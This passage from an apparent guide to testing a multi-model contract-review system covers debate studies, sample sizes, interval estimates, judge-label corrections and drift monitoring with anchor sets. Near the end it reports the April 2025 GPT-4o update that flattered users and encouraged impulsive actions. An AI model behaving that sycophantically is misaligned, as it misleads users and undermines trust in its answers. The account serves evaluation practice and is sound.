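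Research on groups with scattered information may be more relevant. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the facts, and nobody could identify the best candidate from those alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different choices did so more often, even if all those choices were wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. B and C usually read the same contract, so they have less to gain from pooling what they know.

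The company can test the question without deciding whether a model can be sincere. It needs a model that reaches a different verdict from B when given a neutral instruction to review the draft. On the same drafts, the testers compare that model's objections with those of a C instructed to disagree, counting correct objections and needless ones. They then copy Nemeth's method and give D the same objection twice, attributed once to an assigned devil's advocate and once to an independent reviewer. If D accepts the objection more often when it is attributed to the independent reviewer, the company should change the label.

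Giving models a more combative personality seems to achieve little. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker" and had Qwen and Llama debate common-sense questions, with each model given one of the prompts or none. Accuracy across the 81 possible combinations ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and the highest figure is partly due to luck because it is the best of 81. The better of the two models scored 85.5% alone.

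### When discussion helps

Debate compares well with a single answer, but much less well with models that revise their answers alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with solo revision using teams of ten copies of a small model. The copies answered, revised their answers twice and then voted. The study covered three models and two difficult tests, one of mathematics and one mainly of science and logic. In all six combinations, teams that revised in isolation scored higher than teams that debated, by 2 to 28 points, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used more than twice as many tokens. On the mathematics test, Qwen scored higher after reading reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading its peers' reasoning about the same problem (58.8%), though some of the unrelated text may have contained useful arithmetic.

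The worst result came from Ministral on the mathematics test. After reading its peers' responses, it abandoned 70% of its correct answers and corrected only 11% of its wrong ones. On 53% of the problems, at least one copy had the right answer, but the vote was right on 21%.

Smaller losses can also cancel the gains. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *v* the share of right answers lost and *r* the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

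*r* × (1 − *a*) − *v* × *a*.

On the other test, Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers and changed 12.9% of its right ones to wrong. About 60% of its answers were right to begin with, so per hundred answers it gained about 7.6 correct ones and lost about 7.7, leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. A checker that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy improves only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it loses.

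Hao and colleagues found no net gain from debate either. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions whether the copies had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning, but reading each other's reasoning used 57% more tokens. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple vote for two models, with no clear gain for the third. But after debating, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than after reconsidering alone. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three copies that had worked alone. If B and C agree after a discussion, D should treat that as little more than one opinion.

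These studies used copies of one model, mostly small or old, with no assigned roles. Mixing models may help. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) explains how a slight bias in each model and a tendency to conform can lock a group into a biased answer, and finds that using different models makes this less likely. Yao and colleagues got their best result with two copies of Qwen, one of Llama and a judge, which together scored 74.2% on the hard multiple-choice questions, compared with 66.5% for the better single model. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a vote without discussion would have produced.

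Qiu and Gill offer the most encouraging evidence for structured review. On 105 programming tasks, their system of a programmer, a reviewer and a critic, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 87%. A programmer with one reviewer solved 77%. A five-agent system whose reviewers did not talk to each other solved 82%, about five fewer tasks than the three-agent system. The three-agent system doesn't necessarily use less computation than the five-agent one, since its reviewer and critic can exchange up to five rounds of comments on each version.

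The same design did badly at reviewing 100 real code changes until Qiu and Gill altered the rules. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a system for making the comments that human reviewers made and no others. The original version scored 0.457, below a single reviewer's 0.495. In the new version, the critic had to accept a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or state a concern that it could not prove. The reviewer had to answer an unproved concern by citing code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out. The score rose to 0.533, compared with 0.503 for two separate reviewers. Qiu and Gill found the faults and tested the remedy on the same 100 changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

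For contracts, a similar rule would require C to quote the clause that contradicts the draft, and B to quote a clause in reply. An objection that neither can settle from the text should go to a lawyer, because neither can quote an amendment that is missing from the file.

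## Analysing the results and deciding whether the system passes

The contract company now has counts from the exercise, such as 180 of 200 planted errors caught and 144 of 180 correct objections kept. A different set of 200 drafts would have produced somewhat different counts, so the company has to work out how far off each count could be before comparing it with a threshold.

### How many cases a claim needs

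A system that catches all of 100 planted errors could still plausibly have a miss rate of up to about 3%, because a system that misses 3% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). For other sample sizes with no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Supporting the claim that the miss rate is below 5% by the same standard takes 59 cases with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

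Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes far more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 tests without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Sampling will never show that a disastrous error gets through only once in a million drafts.

Comparing two versions takes more cases than most people expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates *p* and *q*, each version needs about

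(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

errors. For 90% and 80%, that is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 errors per version. If both versions see the same drafts, the testers can look only at the drafts on which the versions differ, and usually need fewer. When 8% of errors defeat both versions, about 110 are enough.

Published results often rest on much less. In Dev and colleagues' AgentHarm test, three of the four judges caught 14 of 16 rule-breaking transcripts, or 87.5%. The textbook 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), runs from 71% to an impossible 104%. For 16 out of 16 it would have no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's interval for small samples, which is

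(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

It gives 64% to 97%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Small samples are hard to avoid when labels need experts: Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost around $2 million. (The "exact" Clopper–Pearson method is a little more cautious than Wilson's. For C's 11 catches out of B's 20 misses, it gives 32% to 77%, and Wilson's gives 34% to 74%.)

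### Repeated runs, related drafts and many comparisons

If the testers put each faulty draft through the system three times, they get 600 verdicts but not 600 independent tests, because each draft is just as hard on every run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs for each item and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. In an example with difficulty spread evenly, two runs per item cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per draft, the money is therefore better spent on new drafts.

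The report also has to state what counts as one test. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers cannot work out the share of bad responses from the published figures. That share matters because a user receives only one response to a prompt.

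Drafts about the same contract tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* drafts per contract and a correlation of *r* between their results, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. If the 200 planted errors came from 40 contracts, five each, with a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much information as about 111 independent ones. Miller found a much larger effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

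Testing many things at once also raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose the testers look for weaknesses in all eight groups of planted errors and accept a 5% chance of a false finding in each. Even if no group is weak, they have a 34% chance of wrongly finding at least one weakness. Holm's procedure corrects for this. The testers calculate a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a result at least that bad if nothing is wrong. They compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies this correction to every comparison, so that nobody can leave some out unnoticed.

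Requiring the system to pass every test makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. Suppose there are four kinds of error, and the system must catch at least 45 out of 50 of each kind. A system with a true catch rate of 95% for every kind has a 96% chance of passing each test, but only an 86% chance of passing all four.

### When a model supplies the labels

Lawyers can't label everything, so a model may decide whether C's objections in live work are correct. If *t* and *f* are again the shares of correct and incorrect objections that it accepts, and *r* is the rate it reports, the corrected rate is

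(*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

With *t* = 90% and *f* = 30%, this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, changes a reported 60% to 50%. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

The correction requires *t* to exceed *f*, preferably by a wide margin, and both must be the same in live work as in the sample that lawyers labelled. That sample must also be large. If lawyers label 100 correct and 100 incorrect objections to measure *t* and *f*, the interval around a corrected estimate of 50% runs from 41% to 59%, however many objections the model judges. If the lawyers instead judged 200 random objections themselves, the interval would run from 43% to 57%. Lee and colleagues found the same in a test on people's preferences between chatbots, where human labels alone gave a more precise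 estimate than correcting any of seven judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

The base-rate estimate is less certain when faults are rare. The contract system flags 8.4% of live drafts, and with *t* = 90% and *f* = 5% the formula correctly returns a base rate of 4%. But the company estimated *f* from just 10 false alarms on 200 controls, so *f* could be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%, and the base rate anywhere from zero to 6.5%. If lawyers read 1,000 random drafts and find errors in 40, they can narrow the base rate to between 3% and 5.4%.

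*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a pass mark. If the company knew *t* and *f* exactly, the system would have to flag fewer than 9.25% of drafts to show that fewer than 5% are faulty. When each rate is measured on 200 drafts, the pass mark drops to about 6.8%. The system flags 8.4% of drafts, so it would fail, although only 4% are actually faulty.

Using one pair of *t* and *f* for two systems can be worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models judge answers to biology questions. For one judge, *t* − *f* was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3. Sharing the calibration between the two models gave a confident but wrong estimate of which was more accurate. Fiedler prefers prediction-powered inference, which needs fresh labels for each system but is more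 reliable when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues object that this method gives wrong estimates when the base rate differs between the labelled sample and live work. The contract company can avoid that problem by labelling a random sample of current drafts for each version.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that judging more items does not remove the error that comes from the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that ordinary standard errors, which ignore that choice and the wording of the judge's prompt, were 53% to 70% too small. A company that relies on a model's labels should at least repeat part of the scoring with a second model and a reworded prompt.

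### Found failures and failure rates

The miss rate excludes the testers' successes in the open-ended search. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a weakness exists and what it looks like.

Estimating how often a weakness matters takes a separate step. If the testers discover that the system overlooks references to missing schedules, the case writers write new examples of this error, and the lawyers count how many natural errors are of the same kind. If the system misses 70% of the new examples, and 2% of the month's 400 natural errors are of this kind, five or six of them reach clients each month. The company might fix a serious weakness without waiting for this estimate.

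A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the company knows how good the searchers are. Kaur suggests trying the same search on a system with a known weakness. The contract company could give its searchers a copy of the system in which B never receives the schedules, and see whether they notice. If a search succeeds 90% of the time against a bad system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed search cuts the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time against a bad system but 85% of the time against an acceptable one, even five failed searches are weaker evidence than that. Each search counts as one trial, however many drafts the testers submit, because each attempt depends on the last.

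### From the test set to a month's work

The planted errors are split evenly among eight groups, but real errors aren't. Suppose the system caught 14 of the 25 wrong figures that depend on an amendment, and 166 of the 175 other errors. Only an eighth of the planted errors involve amendments. Among the 40 natural errors that the lawyers found in 1,000 drafts, eight did, or a fifth. The reweighted detection rate is

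0.2 × 14/25 + 0.8 × 166/175 = 87%,

so about 52 errors a month get through instead of the 40 that the raw 90% suggests. Eight out of 40 is itself uncertain, and the plausible range for the share of amendments gives anything from 37 to 75. The system caught 33 of the 40 natural errors when the testers ran them, which fits the estimate but could fit a rate as low as 68%.

The results also need adjusting for the base rate. Half of the test drafts were faulty, so 180 of the system's 190 flags (95%) were correct. In a normal month, when a smaller share of drafts is faulty, about 350 of 830 flags (42%) would be correct.

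### The decision for the contract system

The company decided before the exercise how to interpret each result. A claim is met if the whole 95% interval is on the passing side of the threshold, and not met if the whole interval is on the failing side. If the interval includes the threshold, the claim remains open.

| Claim | Result | 95% interval | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches wrong figures | 38 of 50 | 63% to 86% | At least 90% | Not met |
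| Catches each other kind of error | 47, 47 and 48 of 50 | Lowest 84%, highest 99% | At least 90% | Open |
| Rarely flags sound drafts | 10 of 200 | 3% to 9% | At most 5% | Open |
| C catches what B misses | 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% | At least 60% | Open |
| C keeps its correct objections | 144 of 180 | 74% to 85% | At least 95% | Not met |
| D rules rightly when C is right | 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% | At least 85% | Open |
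| D rules rightly when C is wrong | 91 of 100 | 84% to 95% | At least 85% | Open |
| B's estimates of 90% are accurate | 25 of 50 faulty | Gap of 27 to 53 points | At most 10 points | Not met |
| The system beats B reading three times | 180 against 185 of 200 | −6.5 to +1.5 points | At least +3 points | Not met |

Some claims remain undecided because the set contains too few errors. With 50 errors of a kind, the system must catch all 50 for the interval to lie above 90%, and a system with a true catch rate of 95% would do that only 8% of the time. With about 240 errors of each kind, that system would have a fair chance of an interval above 90%.

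To see what each model contributes, the testers run the same drafts through versions of the system that each lack one model. In the version without D, C writes its objections before seeing B's review, and a flag from either checker holds the draft. The company estimates that a missed error does $2,000 of harm on average and that the ten minutes a lawyer spends on a flagged draft cost $30. The last two columns use the real base rate and the real share of amendments.

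| Version | Amendment errors caught, of 25 | Other errors caught, of 175 | False alarms, of 200 | Errors missed a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 14 | 166 | 10 | 52 | $130,000 |
| Without B | 11 | 159 | 9 | 74 | $170,000 |
| Without C | 12 | 162 | 9 | 65 | $150,000 |
| Without D | 18 | 173 | 16 | 26 | $90,000 |
| B reading three times | 14 | 171 | 10 | 43 | $110,000 |

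Removing D improves the system. The version without D catches 12 drafts that the full system misses and misses only one that the full system catches. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be 0.3%, which is small enough to remain significant after Holm's correction for all ten pairs of versions. Removing D also adds 288 false alarms a month, but with these costs it is still worthwhile as long as a missed error costs more than about $370.

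C's contribution is less certain. The full system catches nine drafts that the version without C misses, but misses three that the version without C catches, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 15% of the time. The components' contributions also can't simply be summed. In the component tests, B by itself caught 180 errors with ten false alarms, exactly as many as the full system, because C's extra catches only make up for the correct flags from B that D overrules.

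The company accepts 40 wrong answers a month, and the best estimate for the full system is 52, so it does not pass. However, 11 of its 20 misses involve amendments, and ordinary software can recognise any draft that cites an amended clause. Suppose 800 drafts a month do. If a lawyer reads all of them and catches the errors, about 16 errors a month still get through, or between 9 and 30 given the plausible range for the miss rate on other errors. The extra reading takes 120 hours and costs $22,000, and it prevents 35 missed errors that would have cost $70,000. The verdict is therefore to restrict the system, letting it release answers on its own unless they cite an amended clause. If the misses had been scattered across all kinds of error, no such rule could have picked them out, so the system would have failed and lawyers would have to keep reading every answer.

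The company also stops using B's estimates to release drafts until someone recalibrates them. Before switching D off, it should retest the version without D on fresh drafts, because it chose that version from five using these 200 errors, and luck usually accounts for part of the best version's score. The retest should compare B and C without D against repeated readings by B, at the same false-alarm rate.

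The $2,000 is a guess, so the company can check whether other figures would change the verdict. At $500 per missed error, the 35 errors would cost $17,500, and having a lawyer read the amended clauses would cost more than it saved. The limit of 40 wrong answers would still require it, so the managers would have to decide whether to go by the limit or the costs.

### What testers notice but no score records

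On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations had generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response and later called this "the wrong call".

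Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that version too eager to keep conversations going. The A/B test may have counted part of the problem as success. OpenAI also believes the sycophancy may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

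One case can't show that testers' instincts should override the numbers. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Their warning was also vague, and some were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

For the contract company, an impression should at least lead to a test. Suppose a lawyer remarks that D's rulings read like summaries of B's review. No threshold covers this, but in an afternoon the testers could change B's reasoning while leaving its verdict alone, and see whether D repeats the new reasoning without checking it. The testers should write down their impressions before they see the scores, because people forget their doubts once they see a good score. The system owner should answer each impression in writing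 before release.

### What the report must contain

An outsider needs enough detail to redo the calculations and disagree with the verdict. Published safety reports rarely allow this. In nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests for a harm rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to document each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results, but the advice applies here just as well. A report on the contract system should contain:

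- the claims, thresholds and stopping rules as they stood before the exercise, and any later change with its reason and effect
- the versions of every model and prompt, the settings and the dates
- who wrote and adjudicated the cases, whom they report to, and what they knew about the system
- for each rate, the number of failures, the number of tests, what counts as one test, how many runs each draft had, which drafts share a contract, and the interval
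- separate results for each kind of error, for planted and natural errors, and for sound drafts
- how often the lawyers disagreed about a label, and the values of *t* and *f* for any model that did the labelling
- the weaknesses that testers found by searching, kept apart from the rates, with the time they spent and the searches that failed
- the base rate, error mix and costs behind the decision, and how far each could change before the verdict did
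- the testers' impressions and the owner's answers
- the verdict, any restrictions, and the kinds of contract that nobody tested

The report should also include a few drafts of each kind, with what B, C and D wrote about them, so that readers can judge whether the errors resemble real ones. The other drafts should stay private.

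## Watching for drift and deciding when to test again

The verdict on the contract system applies only to the versions of A, B, C and D that were tested, with the prompts, thresholds and client questions in use at the time. Abraham and Bucknall point out that after a silent update, the model a company names in its compliance documents may not be the one its supplier is running. The company therefore needs to know which changes invalidate which results, and it needs a way to detect unannounced changes.

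### What each change calls into question

| Change | Results in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of B, C or D | That model's rates, the errors it shares with others, and the system's total | Run the 200-call audit, then the model's component tests, then the whole system on planted errors |
| Edited prompt | The same | Repeat the component tests; for C, include the runs with and without B's review |
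| New threshold for B's estimates | Detection and false-alarm rates | Recalculate B's rates from the logged estimates, and rerun D if it sees B's flags |
| New version of A | The base rate, the mix of errors, and every rate from the old A's drafts | Collect natural errors from the new A and have lawyers label them |
| New mix of contracts | The base rate and the overall detection rate | Reweight the known kinds of error, and write new pairs for new kinds |

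A larger or newer checker still needs testing. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found a reliable gain only from the smallest to the next size up.

A new drafter is the easiest change to overlook, because the checkers stay the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had the same three judges assess repairs that 35 publicly released coding agents had written for 250 software faults. The software's own tests showed which repairs worked. The judges accepted more of the failed repairs from more capable agents, even for the same fault. Eight configurations of a different agent later showed the same pattern. In the contract system, a better A would make fewer mistakes, but B might miss a larger share of them.

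The study also compared 20 pairs of agent versions, using three judges for each pair. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge alone indicated an upgrade that the software tests could not confirm. Correcting a judge's figures with the values of *t* and *f* from the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by *t* − *f*, so it magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour. If *t* − *f* is 0.6 and the new version's work makes the judge's figure three points too high, the corrected figure is five points too high. The 19.5 figure is imprecise because the correction failed in a quarter of the resampled datasets.

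Jiapeng Li recommends giving both versions the same tasks and labelling their current work. The contract company could put 100 questions to the old and new versions of A and have lawyers read both sets of drafts. Adding a judge would save the lawyers little reading, because with 80 labelled tasks, a judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### Choosing an anchor set

To detect unannounced changes, the company needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled drafts that a checker scores repeatedly. The company could take 200 drafts from the exercise, since two lawyers have already confirmed their labels. A reasonable mix might be 60 clearly sound, 60 clearly faulty and 80 borderline drafts, spread over the kinds of contract that clients send. Builders should not use these drafts to improve the prompts.

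The borderline drafts make the set sensitive, because a moderate change in B can reverse the verdicts on them without affecting clear cases. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the same idea to detect changed models. Its method finds "border inputs", for which the same model gives different outputs when asked repeatedly, and tracks how often each output appears. The method was as accurate as those that need more access to the model, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output.

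Borderline drafts also produce more random changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often judges' verdicts change between runs when the model version stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13% and 0.24% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. With 200 anchors, a checker like Sonnet would change 10 to 20 verdicts between two runs of the same version. The company should therefore score the whole set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

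The lawyers' labels must not change. If lawyers relabelled the drafts every month, a growing gap between B and the labels might only mean that the lawyers had become stricter. When the drafts and labels are fixed, any change in the gap must come from a change in B. Eventually a court ruling or a new statute will make some labels wrong. The company then needs a new set with a new baseline, and should test B on both sets for a few weeks so that a change in B doesn't go unnoticed during the switch.

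An anchor set cannot show how B handles anything that isn't in it, such as a new kind of contract, mistakes made by a new A, or a higher base rate. It can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a change. In Zhang and Yang's study, the anchors overstated Gemma's shift but understated GPT-5.5's, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on ordinary proposals. An alarm from the anchors is therefore a good reason to run the component tests, but the size of the shift is a poor guide to how many more errors clients are receiving.

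### Has the checker changed, or the drafts?

If B's estimates start to rise on live drafts, either A is writing worse drafts or B has become stricter, and the two problems need opposite remedies. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes two continuous tests to tell which has happened. One checks the judge's scores on live work for a fall in quality. The other checks the judge's scores on anchors, one of which is picked at random and rescored after every few live items. A change in the judge affects both sets of scores, but worse live work affects only the live scores.

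The anchor test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each anchor, that the judge has become harsher. As long as the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler gains nothing on average. If the judge has become harsher, the money tends to grow. After *n* anchors the gambler has

*M* = (1 + *λ*₁(*q* − *g*₁)) × (1 + *λ*₂(*q* − *g*₂)) × … × (1 + *λ*ₙ(*q* − *g*ₙ)).

Here *g* is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, which both run from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to the gap and halving the result puts it on the same scale. The average gap at the start is *q*. The stake *λ* may depend only on earlier anchors, and a cap on it keeps the money from going below zero. A second gambler reverses the sign and bets that the judge has become more lenient.

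A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. If an alarm sounds when either gambler reaches $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. Suppose *q* is 0.50 and the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.1 lower, so that *g* falls to 0.45. With a stake of 1, the money grows by 5% per anchor and passes $20 at the 62nd anchor. Real gaps vary from draft to draft, which slows the growth.

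A stricter judge also lowers the scores on live work, so the live test may sound first and wrongly suggest that the work has got worse. The guard-window rule deals with this by making the team wait for a set number of live items, *W*, before it blames the product:

- If neither test sounds, report no change.
- If the anchor test sounds first, or within *W* items after the live test, report a changed judge.
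- If the live test sounds and the anchor test stays silent for the next *W* items, report a worse product.

Yitao Li tried this on 1,498 chatbot replies with human ratings. Each run used 1,200 live items, with any change introduced at item 300, and the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one experiment, the judge silently changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. With summaries instead of chatbot replies, it did so in 50 of 60 runs and reported no change in the other 10. Attribution was easy in this case because the new judge was more lenient and the live test looked only for falling scores.

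A stricter scoring prompt made the test harder by making good work look worse. With *W* at 300, the verdicts on the chatbot replies were as follows.

| What really changed | "No change" | "Worse product" | "Changed judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Product | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The method reported a changed judge in 110 of the 120 runs in which the judge had changed, but in only 91 with *W* at 50. In half of the 120 runs the product had become worse too. The rule still counts "changed judge" as the right answer in those runs, because nobody can trust the live scores until someone has recalibrated the judge, but a team that stopped at that diagnosis would miss the product's decline. The anchor set also has to be large enough. In tests with an artificial shift, 50 anchors, one anchor after every 20 items, and a short window, the method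 wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

Many teams instead compare the latest scores with the starting average and raise an alarm whenever an ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.05. On the same anchors, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

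An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the sample size is fixed in advance and the data are tested once. Each further look adds to the risk. If the looks were independent, two weeks of daily tests would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive looks usually share much of their data, so the risk still rises, but more slowly. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks during 200 simulated tosses of a fair coin produced false alarms 16.5% of the time, against 3.1% for a betting test. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year.

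A stricter conventional threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. Page–Hinkley, an older method, kept false alarms to 8% with a threshold that Li had tuned on unchanged streams, but it detected the switch to the more lenient Gemini in only 8% of runs.

### Costs and limits of the betting test

Li's full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live item, or slightly more with the widest window. A version at 21% missed most declines in the product. The contract company would pay less for the extra work, since B already reads every draft. The anchor test took a median of 498 live items, or about 100 anchors, to detect the lenient Gemini. At 20 anchors a day, a similar change in B would take about five days to show. If live drafts raise an alarm, the company can settle it sooner than by waiting for the window to pass. Model calls take seconds, so it can draw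 200 more anchors at random and run them that afternoon.

The anchor test tracks the average gap, so it can miss some changes. If B became stricter about leases and more lenient about employment contracts, the two shifts could cancel out, as they partly did for Gemma. If a change affected only one kind of contract, the others would dilute it. Separate tests for each kind would help, but each would have fewer anchors and need a higher threshold.

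The anchors also cannot show whether B's probabilities match the share of current drafts that are faulty. Farran applies the same betting idea to calibration, comparing each prediction with the outcome. The monitor raises an alarm only if calibration changes, so a checker that had always been overconfident, like B, would not set it off. Each comparison would also require the company to have a lawyer read a draft.

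### Twelve models grading essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) illustrates how large these shifts can be. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores whether a grader is harsh or generous overall, so a team that used it to choose a checker would not have seen the difference.

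Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of versions on the same essays. Every new version shifted the average by more than chance could explain.

| Old version | New version | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

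Sonnet became more generous in one release and much harsher in the next, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next. Rewording the English rubric also considerably changed the ranking of models from lenient to severe, though the ranking stayed largely the same when the Portuguese rubric was reworded.

Correcting each model's average takes few human marks. Without correction, the models' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average difference from the human marks on 10 essays cut the error to 167. Using 30 essays cut it to 162, and using 100 cut it to 160. Thirty essays therefore gave nearly all the benefit of this correction, but most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed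 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is hardly accurate enough to decide who passes.

In the monitoring test, the old and new model versions graded the same 20 essays. This caught the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli added the correction and monitoring tests after the planned analysis, and the human marks came from practice websites, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The whole study made 110,571 calls for about $460, which suggests that cost is not a good reason to skip monitoring.

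The contract company would learn much less from twenty anchors if it recorded only whether B passed or failed each draft. A drop in B's detection rate from 90% to 80% would change about two verdicts on 20 faulty drafts, which could easily be noise. The company should log B's numerical estimates, since they can all move a little before any verdict changes.

### Keeping a test set useful

Anchors show whether a checker has changed, but the company also needs a standing test set to show how well the whole system works. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls red-teaming "often episodic", meaning a team finds a weakness once and may never test for it again. Bousetouane, who works for the maker of a testing tool, proposes that experts write reusable "traps" and add new ones after incidents or changes in regulation. Replaying old conversations isn't enough, because it covers only what has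 already happened.

The contract company would add cases to its set after every confirmed finding. For each case, it would record the source, how often the company has used it and whether builders have read it.

Bousetouane calculates that reuse pays for itself after

*N* = *C*c / (*C*h − *C*e − *r* × *C*r)

runs, where *C*c is the cost of building the set, *C*h the cost of a run that people review in full and *C*e the cost of an automated run. The last term is the share of results that people still check, *r*, times the cost of checking them, *C*r. If the set costs $30,000, a full review $12,000 and an automated run $200, and lawyers still check a tenth of the results at a tenth of the full price, *N* is about 2.6, so the set pays for itself by the third run. The formula leaves out the cost of replacing cases, which may be considerable.

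Test sets need to be replaced because they become less reliable with use. This happens most obviously when a builder reads a draft whose error B missed and adds a line about it to B's prompt. But it can also happen when builders see only the scores. Suppose they try 20 versions of a prompt, all of which really catch 90% of errors, and keep the one that scores best on 200 planted errors. If the versions' misses are unrelated, the winner will score about 94% on average, although it is no better than the rest.

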